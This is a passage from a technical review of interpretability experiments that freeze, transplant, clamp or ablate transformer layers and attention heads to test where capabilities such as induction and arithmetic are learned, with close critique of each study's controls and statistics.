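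The eight tasks also compete for the same weights. The networks normally learn the easy tasks during the freeze window, so freezing half the network at that point could change the order in which it learns them. The network would then have to learn different tasks before addition than it did in the run without freezing, even if the frozen layer had no special role in addition.

It is also unclear whether the freeze could have prevented the collapse, because the first layer was still learning while the second was frozen. If the first layer's representations become more alike, the frozen second layer's outputs can too. The collapse was also mostly over within the first few hundred steps, so a freeze of 1,000 steps covered part of the recovery. So even a large, repeatable delay would have shown only that early learning in the second layer matters, not that the collapse does.

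Billa concludes that the experiment is not reliable causal evidence, which seems right for both directions of effect. The delay after freezing the output-facing layer is the more believable effect because it appeared with both seeds of the two-layer network, but with the second seed the control freeze also caused a delay.

### Can freezing a layer speed up learning?

The run may have been faster after the first layer was frozen only by luck, but freezing a layer can speed up training. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, found a clear mechanism for this in networks that combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. Their test networks had two layers of each kind and learned to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 blanks. With equal numbers of short and long gaps, the recurrent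 layers came to do most of the copying.

Shen and colleagues measured each layer's contribution by replacing its output at one position with the output it would have produced if the digit to be copied had been different, then recording how much this weakened the network's preference for the correct digit. When they froze the recurrent layers partway through training, the contribution of the attention layers rose sharply at once, and the attention layers' gradients gradually grew to about ten times their size in a run without freezing. As with the parallel route in the two-parameter model, the recurrent layers had been removing the error that the attention layers needed to learn.

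If the freeze began before about step 125, the attention layers kept strengthening even after the recurrent layers were unfrozen, but if it began later, the recurrent layers regained the lead. A temporary freeze can therefore cause a lasting relocation, and a small change in its timing can reverse the outcome.

This is an imperfect model for Billa's network, because its two layers are of the same kind. Shen and colleagues expect the problem to be milder in ordinary transformers, where every layer has the same potential to learn retrieval. Competition between equal layers would also not explain why freezing the first layer helps and freezing the second hurts. Testing whether the layers competed would require measuring which layer performs the addition in each trained network.

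Measuring accuracy separately for each stage of learning can also show which part of a capability a freeze delays. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) do this in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, where a four-layer transformer learns the hidden rules of a game in which potions change the properties of stones. In one version, it first learns to choose among the eight stones that can occur in the current game, then to pick the right stone within the correct half of them, and finally to tell which half is correct. Saha and colleagues found that each layer has its own period of training in which freezing it delays the later stages.

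That is better evidence than Billa's that timing and layer both matter, but no statistic had been used to pick out a layer in advance. They trained with three seeds and used the earliest-converging run for each when they analysed the stages. This is reasonable for describing the stages, but it tends to hide how late an untouched run can converge.

### Changing the dimension directly

If the collapse itself drives learning, a more direct test is to change the number of dimensions and leave the weights free to learn. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, did this with small networks that grok. In a network made only of MLP layers, the number of effective dimensions fell most sharply in the deepest hidden layer, much as in Billa's transformers. Kazanskii then added a penalty on the variation of a layer's representations outside their $d^*$ largest directions:

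$$L_{\text{total}} = L+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j>d^*}\mu_j^{(\ell)} ,$$

where $\mu_j^{(\ell)}$ is the variance of layer $\ell$'s representations along their $j$-th largest direction. On modular addition, transformers with the penalty generalized after 33,000 steps on average, compared with 66,400 without it. There were five seeds in each condition, and the standard deviation of the untouched runs was 12,000 steps, so this difference is much harder to attribute to chance than any in Billa's experiment. On a task that combines permutations, the average fell from 72,600 to 48,900 steps, but there the untouched runs had a standard deviation of 33,000. These are also the best settings from a search over several, which makes the improvements look somewhat larger than they would in a fresh set of runs.

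Kazanskii's result makes it more plausible that the collapse affects when a network generalizes. It doesn't show where in the network this happens, because the penalty applied to every hidden layer at once. A network can also reduce the penalty by making all its activations smaller, without using fewer dimensions, so a control would need to penalize the total variance to the same degree. Applying the penalty to only the last layer, and then to only the first, would test Billa's idea more directly than freezing either layer.

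## Freezing low or middle layers during a change of training objective

Ordinary variation between runs could explain all the results of Billa's freeze experiment. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) froze blocks of layers in a larger network and found a clearer pattern. Freezing the flagged block removed most of an improvement, while freezing a control block removed little of it.

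Touchent and de la Clergerie started from ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder with 22 layers and about 150 million weights. An encoder is a transformer in which every token can attend to the text on both sides of it. Encoders usually learn by masked-word prediction, which means filling in tokens hidden during training. Language models that write text learn to predict the next word without seeing later tokens. The researchers trained ModernCamemBERT on next-word prediction for 10 billion tokens of mostly biomedical text, then returned to masked-word prediction for 1 billion tokens. A baseline network had the same data and the same amount of computation but predicted masked words throughout.

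They then fine-tuned both networks on eight French biomedical tasks, such as labelling cancer reports, and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The baseline averaged 58.9 and the network that had switched objectives averaged 61.6, compared with 56.7 for the encoder before any of this training. The gain is probably real, because when the researchers varied the length of the return phase on three of the tasks, the networks that switched objectives scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) also found that next-word prediction followed by masked-word prediction works better than masked-word prediction alone.

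The experimenters induced this lasting change and chose when to switch objectives, so it was not a spontaneous transition. They also measured a final score instead of when something crossed a threshold. The design is still useful for studying transitions because they used a statistic to identify the layers, then repeated the freeze elsewhere in the network and at a different time.

### Dividing by the difference between seeds

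The statistic compares corresponding layers of two networks. Feed the same texts through both, and let each row of $X$ be the vector that one network's layer produces for one text, averaged over its tokens. $Y$ holds the other network's vectors. After centring the columns, compute $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, which record how similar each pair of texts looks to each network. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two records agree:

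$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}} .$$

CKA equals 1 if the records differ only in scale and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating all the vectors of one network leaves $K$ unchanged, so CKA is unaffected if two networks store the same information along different directions, which matters when comparing seeds. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that CKA detected the similarity between corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their seed, where several other measures had failed.

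Touchent and de la Clergerie computed the divergence, $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, between the switched network and the baseline. They then divided it by the divergence between two baseline networks trained with different seeds:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{switched}_\ell,\ \text{baseline}_\ell)}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{baseline}'_\ell,\ \text{baseline}_\ell)} .$$

A ratio of 1 means that changing the objective altered layer $\ell$ no more than changing the seed did. The ratios were between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7, nearest the input, and close to 1 in all higher layers.

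Without the division, a researcher ranking the layers by divergence would have wrongly flagged the middle or late ones, which differ just as much when only the seed changes. The overall divergence was 56.5% between the two training routes, but already 49.7% between the two seeds. If these figures are averages over the 22 layers and the upper layers had a ratio of exactly 1, the low layers differed between the two routes by about 20% and the upper layers by about 76%.

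The ratio is sensitive to small errors in the difference between the two baseline networks, because by the same rough calculation their low layers differed by less than 5%. That figure also comes from a single pair of runs. A layer with a ratio of 44 may therefore not have changed more than one with a ratio of 5. Touchent and de la Clergerie report that the effect of the switch grows with network size, but they base this on raw divergences of 56.5% and 67.2%, which include the ordinary difference between seeds.

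RankMe was hard to interpret because a layer's activations depend on every earlier layer. This is less of a problem here, since only the embeddings come before the flagged layers. But a change in CKA doesn't necessarily affect what a network does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers set the CKA between layers to chosen values while leaving the networks' function almost unchanged. Finding out whether the flagged changes mattered therefore required an intervention.

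### Three freezes

Touchent and de la Clergerie repeated the training with a freeze in one of three positions:

| Layers frozen | When | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 |
| Low (0–7) | Next-word phase | 59.3 |
| Middle (8–14) | Next-word phase | 61.2 |
| Low (0–7) | Return to masked words | 61.2 |
| None, baseline without the switch | – | 58.9 |

Freezing the low layers during the next-word phase removed 2.3 of the 2.7 points that separate the switched network from the baseline.

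The second freeze is a control that tests whether the location of the frozen layers matters. Freezing the middle layers for the same period reduced performance by only 0.4 points, although that block has seven layers and the other has eight. The difference between the two frozen networks, which measures how specific the effect is to the layers frozen, is 1.9 points in the expected direction.

The third freeze, which controls for time, is weaker evidence. It shows that the low layers needed no further changes after the next-word phase, but not that this phase is a special period for them, because the return phase was a tenth as long and its learning rate was falling. Measured by the learning rate summed over all steps, the low layers missed only about 4% as much training in the third freeze as in the first. A fairer comparison would freeze the low layers for equally short periods early and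 late in the next-word phase.

A further control is missing, and it affects the main conclusion. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared a switched network that had frozen low layers with a baseline that had none. Freezing the same layers might have harmed the baseline too, since both objectives changed every layer relative to the original encoder. Let $x$ be the score of a baseline with its low layers frozen during the first phase. The freeze then reduces the benefit of switching by

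$$(61.6-58.9)-(59.3-x) = x-56.6 .$$

If $x$ were still 58.9, the freeze would have removed nearly all of the benefit, as the researchers conclude. If $x$ were as low as 56.7, the original encoder's score, switching would help almost as much with the freeze as without it. The low layers would then be necessary for learning biomedical French under either objective, not specifically for the benefit of the switch.

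### How much the scores can bear

Touchent and de la Clergerie say that freezing the low layers eliminates the benefit, because the frozen network's score did not differ significantly from the baseline's ($p = 0.25$). A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two networks are equally good, since noisy data would give the same result. The frozen network scored 0.4 points above the baseline, and the other two frozen networks scored 0.4 points below the fully trained one. The researchers treat all three differences as negligible. To support that, they would have to set a margin for negligible differences in advance, then show that the uncertainty around each difference lies within that margin.

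The $p$-value also leaves out an important source of variation, the randomness of the training in which the freeze took place. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) distinguishes the randomness of pretraining from that of fine-tuning and from the limited size of the test set. Touchent and de la Clergerie used nine seeds for fine-tuning and evaluation, but each frozen network seems to come from a single training run, and another run might have given a different score. When they varied the length of the return phase, the baseline's average on three tasks moved between 69.1 and 70.4 with no clear trend. An average over eight tasks should be steadier, but this variation suggests that a difference of 0.4 points is too small to interpret. The 1.9-point difference between the low and middle freezes is more convincing, though repeated runs would make the evidence much stronger.

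The paper reports the freeze results only as averages, so readers can't tell which tasks lost performance. Four of the eight tasks accounted for more than 80% of the original gain from switching objectives, while the two tasks of finding medical terms in a text gained at most half a point. If freezing the low layers mainly hurt the four tasks that had gained most, that would be better evidence that it removed this particular benefit than if it hurt all eight equally.

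Where the change happens is also only roughly known. All three freezes used the 22-layer French network, and nobody froze layers 15 to 21. The change may have depended on one of the eight low layers or on several. Freezing them one at a time might not show whether it was one or several, because neighbouring layers could compensate for one another, as induction heads can.

### Copying the trained layers into another network

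Touchent and de la Clergerie tested whether the importance of low layers during training means that their final weights hold the benefit. They copied groups of layers from the finished switched network into the finished baseline and did not train the combined network further. They trained only a linear classifier on its output to classify clinical cases in DiaMED, a task on which the original two networks differed by 7.1 points.

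| Weights copied into the baseline | F1 | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 0% |
| Low layers (0–7) | 31.9 | −12% |
| Middle layers (8–14) | 35.3 | 35% |
| Late layers (15–21) | 32.4 | −6% |
| All attention blocks | 33.9 | 15% |
| All MLP blocks | 35.3 | 35% |
| The complete switched network | 39.9 | 100% |

Copying the low layers into the baseline made it worse. Copying the middle layers helped most, although freezing them had hardly mattered. The low, middle and late groups make up all 22 layers, but the effects of copying each group separately add up to only 1.2 points. The other 5.9 points must depend on combinations of groups, or on the embeddings, which always came from the baseline.

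The two-parameter model shows how a layer can be necessary in its own network but useless in another. One trained network might have $a=2$ and $b=0.5$, and another $a=0.5$ and $b=2$. Both solve the task perfectly because $ab=1$. The solution depends on both weights together, so copying $a$ from the first network into the second gives $ab=4$ and a loss of 4.5, nine times the loss of an untrained network. In the encoder, the upper layers had adapted to the low layers as these changed during the next-word phase, whereas the baseline's upper layers had adapted to different low layers.

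The low layers might also have mattered mainly through their effect on other layers. They could have changed the input to the middle layers and so changed what those layers learned, which would explain why the middle layers carried part of the benefit into the baseline. When the middle layers were frozen, other layers may have learned the same thing. Resetting the low layers of the finished network to their earlier weights would help show whether the network still relies on what they learned.

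The transplants can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because they measure something different from the freezes. The freeze scores come from fine-tuning on eight tasks, which lets the layers adjust to one another again, while the transplant scores come from one task and a network that could not adjust. The transplants also lacked a control for the damage that transplanting does by itself, such as copying low layers between two baseline networks with different seeds. If that also lowered the score by about a point, the loss from copying the switched network's low layers would not be evidence of what those layers had learned.

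Transplanting layers between networks can work when the networks have not diverged far. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) trained one copy of a model on mathematics in English and another on a second language. Combining the middle layers of the first with the outer layers of the second produced a working model. Averaging the two copies' weights where the layers joined brought no significant improvement, which the paper attributes to the copies having trained too briefly to diverge much. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) used the same method on models that reason at length. The combined model kept reasoning in the intended language as long as the swapped layers were below about layer 22. Touchent and de la Clergerie's two networks also had a common starting point, but after 11 billion tokens even two networks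 trained on the same objective had diverged considerably.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Research on editing facts in language models had already found that the place where a model stores a fact can differ from the place where the fact can be changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to locate facts. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how far the answer's probability recovers. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. The layers whose restoration raises the probability most are taken to store the fact.

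Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and tried to replace each fact by editing a single MLP layer. Tracing did not predict which layer to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits even worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked more than 96% of the time in every layer they tested except the last, so there was little left for tracing to predict. For other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained much less on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

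Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation, that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. A successful edit shows that changing a layer is enough to change the answer, whereas freezing a layer tests whether changing it is necessary. Their result is therefore compatible with Touchent and de la Clergerie's, but it does mean that a successful edit is poor evidence that a layer was flagged correctly.

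*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) made this point with a random control. A common method had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. Simple edits worked far better at those heads than at random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads, random heads did just as well, so the apparent advantage of the identified heads had come from using a weak intervention. Of 24 heads they tested one at a time, five could each make the model as truthful as fine-tuning all of it.

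Later studies disagree about how useful location is, partly because they measure it differently. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that causal tracing placed the same fact about the Eiffel Tower at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits worked better in places with stronger tracing effects.

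Two experiments avoid the uncertainty of tracing by choosing in advance where the knowledge is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained new facts into a random 10% of the output vectors in a model's MLPs, then tried to remove those facts. Updating the vectors that held the facts worked no better than updating another random 10%. The $p$-values were all above 0.3, which doesn't prove equality, but the average differences on the main measure were also below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

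Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, inserted invented personal data into known weights and tested whether it could resurface after removal. Existing removal methods hardly distinguished the weights that held the data from other weights. A simple method given the correct weights left the fewest e-mail addresses recoverable, although the best existing method was equally resistant for numerical data. So location may matter more for removing knowledge thoroughly than for changing the model's answers. However, their comparison does not include the same simple method applied to random weights, the control that made Lee and colleagues' result informative. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, included such a control and found that edits were harder to undo when they targeted the MLP layers that look up a fact than when they targeted the parts with the largest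 effect on the output.

Training only the located layers has also had mixed results. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared this with training all layers in five model families, using criteria fixed beforehand. Local training sometimes helped, but the two rules proposed to predict when it would help both failed when tested on new models.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found one reason why such predictions fail. They located 800 weight matrices that a model used for arithmetic, froze the rest and fine-tuned the model. This worked better than training everything, but no better than leaving 800 random matrices free. During ordinary fine-tuning, the model had come to use other matrices for arithmetic, especially in attention, so the freeze had prevented training of matrices that the model would have come to need. Results improved considerably when they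 located the matrices after a complete run and repeated the training with those matrices free.

Touchent and de la Clergerie's flag had the same advantage. It came from networks that had already finished training, so they knew where the change had ended up before they chose which layers to freeze. Gradients or curvature measured before a transition don't provide that information, so a flag from early in training could fail even where one from a completed run succeeds.

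## Training with only one induction head available

A statistic can correctly identify the head that contributes most to a transition even if the transition would have happened without that head. Singh and colleagues show this most clearly, in a transformer small enough for them to test every second-layer head separately. They identified heads by their attention patterns rather than by gradients or curvature, but they switched heads off throughout training as well as afterwards, which few studies of induction heads have done.

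### A task that requires looking up a label

Each training sequence consists of a handwritten character, a label, a second character, a second label, and then one of the two characters again. The network has to give the label that followed that character, so after "A 0 B 1 A" the answer is 0. The labels are random in every sequence, so the network can't memorize them and has to look them up. With 50 characters and five labels, there are 78,400 different training sequences. The transformer has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs.

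Early in training, accuracy settles at 50%. By then the network has learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence and divides its probability equally between them. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%. Then the loss drops abruptly and accuracy climbs to 99.99%. The trained network also handles characters it never saw in training and new pairings of labels, so it has learned a general procedure.

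Singh and colleagues measure each second-layer head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads develop some induction strength, but head 3 develops it first and ends up strongest, so anyone watching these scores would single it out.

### Removing head 3 after training and throughout it

Removing head 3 from the finished network lowered accuracy by about one point, and with only head 3 left on, the network was still right 98% of the time. From the removals alone, a researcher might conclude that no head matters much. Leaving on one head at a time is more informative. With only head 2, for example, the network was right just 75% of the time. Accuracy in this test closely follows induction strength, so the flag correctly marks the head that contributes most.

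Singh and colleagues trained eight networks, each with a single second-layer head and the same starting weights as the full network. All eight went through the transition, though later than the full network, and seven of them did it without head 3.

The flag still contained some information about timing, because head 3 learned faster alone than any other head. Over five random starts, the heads that were strongest in the full network tended to learn soonest alone, although this correlation was weaker than the one between strength and accuracy. This resembles the toy model with a parallel route, where an early lead decided which route the model used.

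Part of the delay comes from having only one head, whichever head remains, since even the network that kept head 3 learned more slowly than the full one. When Singh and colleagues allowed head 3 and any one other head to learn, the loss curve was almost the same as with all eight. The network with only head 3 was apparently slower because it lacked a second head, and it hardly mattered which one.

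They don't report a run with only head 3 off and the other seven able to learn, which would correspond most closely to freezing a flagged head. They also don't report a control run with only head 6, the weakest, off. Comparing these two runs would avoid the large loss of capacity.

The order in which heads emerge poorly predicts which one would take over. In the full network, head 1 is the second to emerge and the second strongest, but alone it is the third slowest of the eight. Singh and colleagues examined whether later heads specialize in correcting the mistakes of earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. Head 3 makes relatively many copying errors on two of the five labels, where heads 1 and 5 make almost none. But the other heads generally do worse than usual on the sequences that head 3 gets wrong when acting alone, perhaps because those sequences are harder. Head 5, for example, is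 right on 56% of them, compared with 65% overall.

Singh and colleagues also caused relocation with all eight heads available. They clamped one second-layer head to always divide its attention equally between the two labels, so it could not help choose between them. The network did not use that head, and the usual transition took place in the others. When they clamped the head to attend only to the wrong label, the network instead learned to copy both labels and then subtract the wrong one. The head had the worst possible induction score, yet the network was using it to find the answer. Searching only for high induction scores would miss this kind of relocation.

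### Supplying the circuit one part at a time

To find out why the loss drops so abruptly, Singh and colleagues returned to the circuit that uses head 3 as its only induction head. They supplied parts of this circuit in perfect form from the first training step and let the network learn the rest.

| Supplied by clamping | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
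| Previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Still a plateau and an abrupt drop |
| All of layer 1's work | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Layer 1's work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1's work and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth curve |
| Layer 1's work and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

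The iterations are probably training sequences, since the paper measures training in sequences elsewhere. With a batch size of 32, a drop lasting 200,000 sequences would take about 6,250 optimizer steps, and one lasting 75,000 would take about 2,300.

In the first clamp, one first-layer head always attends to the previous token. The transition still occurs, so some of the remaining parts must have to learn together. Clamping all of layer 1 takes two passes through the network. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the second layer first receives "A A 0 B A", where each label is replaced by the character before it. Head 3 computes its attention pattern from this version, then applies the pattern to the original sequence to copy a label. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task somewhat easier than usual. In an ordinary network, the second layer has to separate a token from the information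 about its predecessor, because both are in the same vector. Skipping that step may account for some of the reduction from 200,000 to 75,000.

The researchers clamped head 3's attention entirely to the correct label, so the model no longer had to learn matching. Only copying was left to learn, and the plateau disappeared. Based on these clamping experiments, they divided the circuit into three subcircuits: layer 1's computation, matching (by the induction head's query and key weights) and copying (by its value and output weights).

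Singh and colleagues also tested checkpoints of an ordinary run, supplying a perfect attention pattern only during testing. Copying seemed to appear abruptly in these tests too, so the checkpoints would not have revealed the smooth curves.

Matching and copying, two of the three subcircuits, are both in head 3, so correctly identifying that head still doesn't show which of them is delaying the transition. Matching takes longer to learn when there are more characters to tell apart, but copying doesn't. Adding labels makes copying much slower to learn and leaves matching as quick as before. Both changes delay the transition in the full network. Freezing head 3 would stop both subcircuits from training at once, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

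Supplying a useful attention pattern can also slow learning. Learning became far slower when Singh and colleagues clamped every first-layer head to the previous token. Ablations of the finished network suggest that this happened because clamping all eight heads gave the network more previous-token heads than it needed and took away the ones it used for copying. Three of the heads provide the previous-token information, and the other five help with copying. Removing those five lowered accuracy to 34%, even with the second layer's attention patterns held at their normal values.

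An experimenter can also restrict learning to the flagged parts instead of supplying them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer by 19 parameters, three of which grow larger than the rest and together perform exactly the steps of an induction head. When only these three could change, the induction head still emerged, slightly sooner than without the restriction. Learning in these three parameters was therefore sufficient for the transition. Training was not slowed as it was in the single-head networks, perhaps because this model had no additional induction heads that could have helped.

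### Why fixing the final weights is a poor substitute

An apparently simpler way to supply layer 1 is to copy in its finished weights and freeze them. The benefit depends on which seed the weights came from, because layers in different runs pass information through different directions.

The choice of directions is largely arbitrary. Suppose a previous-token head writes its output with the matrix $W_O$ and an induction head reads it with the key matrix $W_K$. Leaving normalization aside, the attention scores depend on these matrices only through their product, and for any rotation $R$

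$$W_O W_K = (W_O R)(R^\top W_K) .$$

A rotated first layer works equally well if the second layer is rotated to match. With any other second layer, the information is still present, but not in the directions that layer uses. A second layer trained on top of a frozen first layer therefore has to find the right directions, which Singh and colleagues call routing. It has a head start if its starting weights are the same as in the run that produced the frozen layer. A transplant from the same seed therefore overstates how much time the supplied function saves, while one from another seed understates it.

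Freezing a layer at its current weights avoids the initial mismatch, because the rest of the network has been adapting to that layer during training. But the frozen layer can no longer adjust the directions it reads from or writes to, so the other layers have to make every adjustment. This loss of flexibility may partly explain a delayed transition. Freezing a control layer would reveal the problem only if that layer interacts with the rest of the network to a similar extent.

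Clamping activations avoids the difficulty but requires knowing the correct activations in advance. Singh and colleagues could write down a perfect attention pattern because they already understood the circuit. Someone who flags a layer by its curvature usually has no such pattern, so freezing, resetting or reinitializing the weights may be the only options.

### Heads that change without any intervention

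Relocation is easy to recognize if the same heads perform induction throughout a run without interventions, but in larger language models these heads often change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads through the training of three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, using up to ten checkpoints for each. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended at least 50 times as strongly to the token it should copy as to an average other position.

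In all three models, the set of heads that first passed this test differed considerably from the final set. Xu measured the overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|\text{early} \cap \text{final}|}{|\text{early} \cup \text{final}|} .$$

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, heads joined and none dropped out, but in the other two models strong early heads lost their role. After about 6 billion training tokens, Pythia's two leading heads had nearly equal induction scores of 172 and 164. At the end of training, the first was still the strongest, at 182, but the second had fallen to the threshold. An experimenter comparing their scores at the time of the transition would have had little reason to choose one over the other.

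Xu also computed the effective number of dimensions of each head's output, using squared singular values as in the second version of RankMe. In Pythia's strongest head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 at about 0.5 billion tokens, long before the head passed the induction test. But it also rose in the heads that later dropped out, so this earlier sign wouldn't have shown which heads would last.

A head can lose its induction pattern and still matter for induction. To check this, Xu removed heads from the finished models and measured how often they still completed a repeated pair of random tokens. The three heads that had dropped out in Pythia now directed most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it was. Removing them had cost 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but made no difference at the end. In OLMoE the result depended on what the head had become:

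| OLMoE head | Early induction score | Final induction score | Role at the end | Effect of removal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 | Attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token | −3.1 points |
| Layer 10, head 2 | 59 | 20 | Attends to the first token of the text | −0.3 points |
| Layer 3, head 15 | at most 1 | at most 1 | Attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token | −3.2 points |

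These effects are larger than they look, because the intact models complete only about 4% to 5% of the pairs at the final checkpoint. Removing the first or third head in the table eliminates more than half of those completions. The third head's induction score never exceeded 1, so a search for relocation by induction score would have missed it.

Xu had only one training run per model, which leaves open how typical this turnover is. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds, and one of Pythia 1B. They examined the models' ability to match a verb to its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The models learned this within about the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and accuracy changed little afterwards. No model had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at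 the end of training.

Yao and colleagues measured each head's importance by intervening on it at every checkpoint. They replaced its output with an average, and also with its output for the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural, so their result doesn't depend on recognizing a particular attention pattern. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15, the last layer, accounted for most of the effect at first. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Flagging the last layer would therefore have been correct at the time of the transition but out of date an eighth of the way through training, even with no layers frozen.

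The neurons that process the subject's number were more stable. Of the 21 that mattered at step 18,000, 18 still belonged to the corresponding set at the end of training. The head that carried their information changed, however, so an experimenter could find relocation among heads but not among neurons. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also describes heads joining and leaving circuits during training. Yao and colleagues summarize that paper as finding that the overall procedure stayed the same even when the parts changed.

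If an experimenter freezes an induction head in one of these models and later finds other heads performing its function, those heads might have done so without the freeze. The right comparison is with an untouched run at the same step, ideally from the same starting weights. Singh and colleagues found that changing the order of the data made little difference in their small network, so differences between runs with the same starting weights would be easier to attribute to the intervention. For a large model, the experimenter would first need several untouched runs to see how much the set of heads varies between runs.

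### Attempts in larger language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the single-head experiment in a large language model. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, suggest removing induction heads during training as future work. They were interested in function-vector heads, which represent the task that a series of examples demonstrates, such as translating a word. In seven Pythia models, many of these heads started with high induction scores and later lost them. Blocking early induction might therefore damage a different ability that the same heads acquire thousands of steps later. Or it might make no difference, since some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

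Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt at larger scale, in an appendix to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They wanted to train a language model that could not copy by induction. In a model with 160 million weights, they reinitialized any head whose induction score rose above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But as training continued, about three times as many heads reached a score of 0.25 as in a model trained without this intervention. Induction had either spread to other heads or kept returning to the same ones.

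This agrees with the relocation in the small network, with some reservations. The rule stopped any head from staying above 0.3, so it favoured many weak heads over a few strong ones. Şahin and colleagues also don't describe a control in which they reinitialized unflagged heads equally often. The result depended on the optimizer too, because when they also cleared its running averages for the affected heads, training got stuck and induction scores increased in every head. Experimenters who reinitialize heads therefore need to report what they did with the optimizer's state, since it can change the outcome.

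They also added a loss term that penalized the induction pattern. When they applied it to random sequences, the pattern disappeared there but persisted in ordinary text. When they applied it to the training text, induction scores fell everywhere, but the model could still repeat random sequences because its heads had learned to read the information from a neighbouring position instead. Someone looking only at induction scores would have thought the penalty prevented the transition.

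Removing the reason for learning to copy finally prevented most induction heads from forming. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights and left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen earlier in the text, about 32% of all tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads suddenly reached induction scores above 80%. In the altered model, only one head did, its score rising gradually over 1,800 steps, and the abrupt improvement in predicting later tokens disappeared. The altered model still learned tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital from examples, at about the same time as the ordinary one.

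Unlike the head reinitialization, this experiment has a control for the amount of training signal. Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, this control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model whose training did not reward copying. Copying therefore failed because of which tokens they excluded, and the reduction in training signal had almost no effect. But the intervention affects every head at once, so it cannot show whether the transition depends on any particular head.

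Another of their tests suggests that the starting weights already favour certain heads. They gave a randomly initialized model the output of a layer that, by step 5,000 of training, contained a previous-token head. The highest induction score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads in this test were also among the top five at the end of training. A researcher could use this test to flag heads before the transition, then switch them off throughout training and compare the result with switching off an equal number of other heads in the same layers.

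## Blocking query-key learning or a syntactic attention pattern

Singh and colleagues found that any second-layer head could learn induction when it was the only one available. Each of those heads could still train its query and key weights, which normally do the matching that induction requires. A stricter test prevents every head from learning these weights. Another test discourages a particular attention pattern wherever it appears. Both tests show whether a function depends on the mechanism it normally uses, but they give less information about which layer or head it needs.

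### Leaving every query and key weight random

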